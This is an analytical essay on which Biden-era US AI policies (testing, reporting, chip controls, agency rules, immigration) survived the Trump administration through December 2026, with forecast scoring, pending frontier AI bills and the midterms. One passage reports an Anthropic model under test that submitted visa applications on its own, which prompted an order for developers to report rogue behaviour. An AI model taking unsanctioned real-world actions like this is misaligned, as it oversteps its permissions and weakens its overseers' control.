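Support from experts and companies for admitting AI workers from abroad also deserves somewhat less weight. Companies gain from a larger pool of applicants and universities from more foreign students. Any harm falls on competing American workers, who rarely write reports on national security. AI specialists may be right that foreign researchers strengthen the industry but still know little about how the H-1B programme affects programmers' wages.

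The conflict was also only partial. Trump claimed to want the most skilled foreigners, and he could have used the national-interest exception to exempt AI researchers from the fee without giving up his case against outsourcing firms. There is no public sign that he exempted the researchers as a group.

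## What the surviving measures have in common

Unusually, Trump dropped Biden's plan to admit more foreign AI experts and brought none of it back. The table splits the eight groups of measures into 17 and omits the voluntary review of models under EO 14409, which was new in 2026.

| Measure | Legal form | Who bears the cost | Purpose under Biden | Purpose under Trump | Outcome | Working in practice? |
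|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing of frontier models | Commerce Department office, no statute | Taxpayers | Safety, security and rights | Security and competitiveness | *Kept*, *narrowed* | Yes until May 2026, harder to tell since |
| Reports by frontier developers | Unfinished rule | Developers | Early warning of dangerous models | None | *Dropped* | No, only one survey |
| Checks on foreign cloud customers | Unfinished rule | Cloud companies | Spot foreign training runs | Keep chips from Chinese companies | *Dropped*, partly *revived* | Too early to tell |
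| AI officers and inventories | OMB memorandum, plus a statute for inventories | Agencies | Oversight | Adoption and public trust | *Kept* | Yes |
| Risk rules for agencies | OMB memorandum | Agencies | Protect rights and safety | Public trust and faster adoption | *Rewritten*, *narrowed* | Partly |
| Equity duties and notices | OMB memorandum | Agencies | Fair treatment | None | *Dropped* | No |
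| Faster military adoption | Presidential memorandum | Taxpayers | A lead over rivals, with safeguards | A lead over rivals, at speed | *Kept* | Yes |
| Bans and safeguards for national security AI | Presidential memorandum and framework | Military and intelligence agencies | Protect rights and safety | Prevent censorship and unlawful surveillance | *Narrowed*, partly *dropped* | Mostly secret |
| DNA screening | Condition of research funding | Suppliers and researchers | Limit AI-enabled biological threats | Safer biological research | *Revived*, *rewritten* | Not yet |
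| Computing for academics | National Science Foundation programme | Taxpayers and donor companies | Wider access to research | Same | *Kept* | Yes |
| Research on interpretable, controllable AI | Presidential memorandum | Taxpayers | Prevent accidents and misuse | Dependable AI for defence | *Kept* | Unclear |
| Federal land for data centres | Executive order | Developers | Build AI at home with clean power | Build AI at home quickly | *Rewritten*, *narrowed* | Sites chosen, none finished |
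| Chip controls on China | Agency rules | Chipmakers | Keep a lead | Keep a lead and earn revenue | *Kept*, *narrowed* | Partly |
| Worldwide chip tiers | Agency rule | Chipmakers | Control the spread of chips and models | None | *Dropped*, partly *revived* | No, never enforced |
| Help with model security | Presidential memorandum | Taxpayers | Find spies and weak points | Help companies protect their models | *Rewritten* | Mostly secret |
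| Hiring AI experts | Executive order and personnel programmes | Taxpayers | More AI skill in government | Same | *Revived* | Slowly |
| Admitting AI experts from abroad | Presidential memorandum | Little direct cost | More AI skill in the country | None, in favour of protecting American workers | *Dropped* | No |

By December 2026, 12 of the 17 measures had continued in some form or come back, parts of two more had returned, and three had gone completely. But only four of the 12 have a clear public record of doing what they were meant to do: the testing (at least until May), the officers and inventories, military adoption, and computing for academics.

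Nine of the ten measures that taxpayers or agencies pay for lasted, compared with three of the six that companies or researchers pay for. These counts depend on how one divides up the policies. Listing Biden's terms for federal land separately would add several losses among the measures that companies pay for.

### Pairs that differ in one main respect

Comparing similar measures that had different outcomes reveals more about causes than the totals do. The clearest comparison is between the risk rules and equity duties in OMB's 2024 memorandum on agencies' use of AI. Both had the same legal form, took effect together and applied to the same agencies. OMB then revised them together, keeping most of the risk rules and dropping the equity duties that went beyond existing law. Inertia, timing and legal form can't explain the difference, so the most likely reason is that the rules and duties had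 different purposes.

Even this pair is imperfect, because OMB also dropped the requirement to tell people when AI had contributed to a decision against them, and that requirement has no special connection with equity. Notices make work for an agency and give people grounds to complain, so officials may have cut what was burdensome as well as what they disliked politically.

The Commerce Department's voluntary testing programme continued while its compulsory reporting programme ended, although both dealt with dangerous abilities in the same companies' models. By July 2025, Whitford (2025) already saw continuity in studying and testing advanced models in *On AI security risks, US plan shows overlap between Trump, Biden*, even though Trump was mocking Biden's "crazy rules" at the time.

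The obvious difference between the institute and the reporting rule is that only the rule would have compelled companies to act, but they also differed in two other ways. In January 2025 the institute already had staff and signed agreements, while the rule was still a draft. The rule also relied on the Defense Production Act, which some Republicans thought Biden was misusing. A finished rule with a firmer legal basis might have lasted longer.

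Trump's later conduct makes it hard to believe that he objects to compulsion as such. His administration forced Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 in June 2026, and since then the line between voluntary and compulsory has blurred further:

- In late September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary, while Gold and Talcott (2026), in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*, reported questions about how anyone would enforce it.
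- In October, Trump's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to report rogue behaviour by their models. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, traces this to an incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications. "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" was the message to companies, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.
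- In early December, six companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month and set January dates for control standards and board reviews. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, names them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX.

Companies that saw what happened to Anthropic may not feel free to refuse such requests. So without writing a rule, the government has recovered some of what the reporting rule would have given it.

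Help with model security and limits on chip exports both aim to keep American AI ahead of China's, but only the export limits cost companies sales. Trump's officials revised the security help once and the export limits repeatedly, but the core controls on China remain in force. A measure that costs an industry billions can therefore last, even if the cost leads officials to keep changing it.

Diplomacy and secrecy weaken this comparison, since a president can trade chip sales in negotiations and the public sees little of the security help.

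Of the pairs, federal hiring and skilled immigration have the least in common. Both were meant to supply scarce skills, but federal jobs go mostly to Americans, while skilled immigration fills jobs with foreigners. The employers also differ, and a president has much more control over federal hiring than over visas. Federal hiring also suffered badly in 2025 before it recovered.

The immigration policy might have survived with a different balance among Trump's advisers. In *The National Security Memo on AI*, an article for the Institute for Law & AI, Shaw (2025) describes a divided camp around Trump at the start of his term. His AI adviser Sriram Krishnan and Elon Musk supported the H-1B visa, while Stephen Miller, who had promoted cuts to it in the first term, was about to return to the White House. Trump had just said that "we need smart people coming into our country".

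### Which explanations the pairs leave standing

Officials rewrote, renegotiated or restarted every surviving measure in these pairs, so inertia explains little about their survival. Inertia did help end the two unfinished rules, because a draft rule does not take effect unless somebody works on it.

Vague wording wasn't necessary for survival either, since the risk rules for agencies were detailed and many of those details remain. White House advisers can't explain much of the contrast within each pair, because largely the same few people handled both measures.

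Industry support helps, but it did not save the immigration measures, which AI companies wanted. A rule that fits better is that a measure lasted unless it clashed with one of Trump's political commitments or the companies paying for it objected. DNA screening fits this rule, since many suppliers want a legal duty to screen. The chip controls on China are an exception, since they lasted despite Nvidia's long-standing objections. The safeguards on national security AI are hard to classify, since no company paid for them and Trump left them alone for 16 months before calling them ideological.

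It is easy to find a rule that fits 17 cases after seeing the results, so predictions people made beforehand are a fairer test of how much they understood.

### Forecasts made before the results

The Foreign Policy Research Institute published its forecast in May 2024, six months before the election. Shaw and Robusto published theirs in January 2025, and Robusto wrote just after Trump revoked EO 14110. In the table, "stays" includes measures that officials rewrote or revived, and a dash means the forecaster made no clear prediction.

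| Subject | Foreign Policy Research Institute | Shaw | Robusto | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing of models | – | Stays | Stays | Stayed |
| Compulsory reporting | Goes | – | Goes | Went |
| Risk rules for agencies | Stays | – | Goes | Stayed, rewritten |
| Bias and discrimination terms | – | Goes | – | Went |
| Guidance protecting people from harmful AI decisions | Stays | – | – | Mostly went |
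| Chip controls on China | Stays | – | – | Stayed, narrowed |
| Protection against foreign theft of AI | – | Stays | – | Stayed, rewritten |
| Power and sites for data centres | – | Stays | – | Stayed, without clean power |
| Computing for academics | – | Stays | Stays | Stayed |
| Government hiring | – | Stays | – | Cut, then revived |
| Skilled immigration | Uncertain | Uncertain | – | Went |

The forecasters got 12 of 14 predictions right, excluding the two "uncertain" entries. This scoring is generous, because several predictions were only that something "may" happen, and a prediction counts as right even if the measure lost important parts. The score also depends on when the predictions are checked. Shaw's prediction about hiring would have looked wrong in the summer of 2025, after the dismissals and before the Tech Force.

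Of the two misses, Robusto's is debatable. He thought OMB's guidance was in more danger than the other measures, and OMB did replace both memoranda within weeks, but most of the system they had set up continued. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's miss is clearer. The institute thought work on protecting consumers from harmful AI decisions was unlikely to cause serious controversy, because both presidents had built on that theme.

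Shaw's predictions were the most accurate, and his reasons also held up. He thought voluntary testing might survive because it placed no duties on companies, and he expected Trump to support AI's energy needs without the emphasis on clean power. A year before the H200 sales, he warned that Trump could use export controls as bargaining chips. He also said the White House might find it more convenient to repeal all of NSM-25 and replace the parts it wanted, which is roughly what it did.

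CFR's *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order*, published the day after Trump signed EO 14179, can't be scored as a forecast because no mix of outcomes would have contradicted it. It sets out three paths: keep Biden's policies while removing the burdensome parts, repeal them and start again, or repeal them without replacing them. Trump took all three, with OMB's memoranda following the first, NSM-25 arguably the second, and the reporting duty the third. The article's caution was sensible, given what nobody could yet know.

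None of the four predicted that Trump would ask to examine models before release, or that his officials would use export law to take one off the market. The Foreign Policy Research Institute came closest when it warned that an unexpected breakthrough might catch the next administration off guard. But it meant a different kind of AI, and Mythos was a more capable version of a familiar kind.

### Would a simple rule have done as well?

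The ten subjects on which somebody made a prediction can also test some very simple rules:

| Rule | Right, out of 10 | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Everything stays | 7 | Reporting, bias terms, guidance on harmful decisions |
| Voluntary measures stay, and anything binding on companies goes | 7 | Chip controls, bias terms, guidance on harmful decisions |
| Equity goes and everything else stays | 9 | Reporting |

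The rule that voluntary measures survive does no better here than assuming that nothing will change. It also fails on two subjects outside the ten. DNA screening came back stricter, even though it binds suppliers who want federally funded customers. Biden's immigration policy imposed nothing on companies but did not survive.

The equity rule did about as well as the specialists, who got 12 out of 14 right (86%). It didn't require hindsight, because Republicans had campaigned in 2024 against what their platform described as left-wing ideas in Biden's AI order. It would still have missed the loss of skilled immigration, which the specialists were right to be unsure about. With only ten subjects, one different result would change each score by ten percentage points, so the gap between seven and nine means little.

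The specialists added insight into how measures would change. Robusto expected the testing institute to be renamed to emphasize innovation and American leadership, and a little over four months later it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. No simple rule would have produced that prediction or Shaw's point about clean power.

### One year of the AI Action Plan

A measure that stayed on the books may still have produced little work. Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) offers the broadest check, covering all 103 recommendations in the Plan. As of 27 August 2026, it found that:

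- Agencies had completed 7 (7%).
- They had partly carried out 54 (52%).
- Work was in progress on 9 (9%).
- The public could not verify the status of 33 (32%).

"Completed" here means that an agency had produced a public document, programme or similar output, whether or not that output had achieved anything. The Wilson Center, a policy institute in Washington, broadly approves of the Plan, but it found much less evidence of money spent, infrastructure built or workers trained than of guidance and announcements. Progress was best where one department could finish a task by publishing something, and worse where the task needed construction, money from Congress, or agreement with companies and foreign governments.

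Several measures that began under Biden show the same gap between activity and demonstrated results. The federal institute had published evaluations of several Chinese models, but nothing public showed that agencies used the findings when buying AI or protecting infrastructure. The computing programme had helped more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students, but the market in computing power that Trump's advisers wanted didn't exist. Two data centre projects had entered the government's fast-track permit system, but there was no evidence yet that permits came any faster.

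The review is limited evidence about Biden's measures, because many of the 103 recommendations had no Biden equivalent and work the public can't verify may still be happening. It also describes a single point in time. In August the Wilson Center found no replacement for the 2024 DNA screening framework, but the White House published one ten weeks later. The review's judgement that the administration had yet to make major revisions to Biden's chip controls is doubtful, because by then officials had stopped enforcing the worldwide tiers and opened the way for H200 sales to China.

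The tasks completed under Biden also leaned towards paperwork. In April 2024, his White House announced that agencies had finished every action due within 180 days of EO 14110, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute. Many of those actions were reports and guidelines. Both administrations could meet deadlines for documents, so a long list of completed tasks is weak evidence that a policy works.

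### What a statute protects

The record since 2025 supports the usual advice to write a measure into law so that it outlasts a president, but only for some kinds of law. The Advancing American AI Act requires agencies to list their uses of AI, so OMB had to keep the inventories whatever it thought of them. The Export Control Reform Act, by contrast, mostly gives the executive branch powers to use at its discretion. Biden used it to create the worldwide chip tiers, and four months later Trump's officials used that discretion to stop enforcing them.

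Statutes can also restrain a new president's own policies. A judge struck down the $100,000 visa fee mainly because Congress controls taxes. The ruling removed one obstacle that Trump had added, but it did not restore Biden's immigration policy.

Supporters of the federal testing institute have wanted a statutory duty of this sort for years. According to Robusto, a coalition of more than 45 companies and other groups, including Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Palantir, backed such a law in the last Congress before Trump's return. Members of both parties sponsored bills, but none passed.

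In the latest attempt to put the institute into law, the House Science Committee voted unanimously on 25 June 2026 for a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports. The bill would rename the office once more, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice the current appropriation. Congress would still have to vote the money each year. Obernolte called the sum "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment. The committee also voted 29 to 0 in favour of putting the computing programme for academics into law.

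By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Part of the reason may be that lawmakers have attached contentious provisions to popular ones. In June, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a wider package that would have put existing programmes into law and overridden state AI laws for three years (Kelley (2026), *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). The Foreign Policy Research Institute had warned in 2024 that Congress increasingly ties separate disputes together, so that both stall. Even a testing office with unanimous support in committee can fail this way, without anyone voting against it.

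### The frontier AI bills of late 2026

More ambitious bills would turn parts of the voluntary system into legal duties. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced in July with Trahan among the cosponsors, would have required large developers to manage risks, accept independent audits and report serious incidents, all under uniform national standards (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)).

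*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals Congress had by December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
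| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Main control | Power to block, without binding federal safety standards | Approval before each release | Binding standards, and limits on how fast abilities grow |
| Republican backing | None formally | None | Maloy |

The newest, the SAFE AI Act, is still a discussion draft. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) announced its outline on 19 November. The act would almost immediately give the commerce secretary emergency powers to halt a model, but most other provisions would take 18 months to start.

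According to Hashim and colleagues, the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. Their description fits the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in June better than it fits EO 14409, which rules out compulsory licensing. If they are right, a Democratic senator is trying to write a Republican president's practice into law, which would be stronger evidence of agreement between the parties than any measure that merely continued.

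A statute can also make a weak policy last. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) criticised a draft that Anthropic had circulated in Congress as much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop and prevent stronger rules later. A coalition letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), similarly opposes trading state laws for weaker federal standards. Its signatories accept that voluntary agreements have made companies more open, but want audits and safety standards to be compulsory.

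### The 2026 midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026, taking seven Senate seats from Republicans (Mesa, 2026, *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*). *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a client note from the law firm WilmerHale, puts the totals at 256 seats to 169 in the House and 55 to 44 in the Senate, with a few races undecided. Candidates from both parties had campaigned on AI's effects on jobs, electricity bills and children.

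This improves the prospects for legislation less than the margins suggest. On those figures, a bill backed by every Democrat would still need five Republican senators to get past a filibuster. Overriding a Trump veto would take about 34 Republicans in the House and 12 in the Senate. The current bills also have only until January to pass.

Control of the committees matters sooner, because it brings the power to hold hearings and demand documents. WilmerHale expects Democrats to ask what evaluations the federal testing institute now performs and how changes of staff and leadership have affected its independence. It also expects questions about chip exports and the limits on military AI. The answers could help show which measures work in practice.

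Oversight may lead companies to keep their voluntary commitments more carefully, or to promise less, if they expect to answer for those commitments under subpoena. WilmerHale advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that these match what they tell Congress and regulators.
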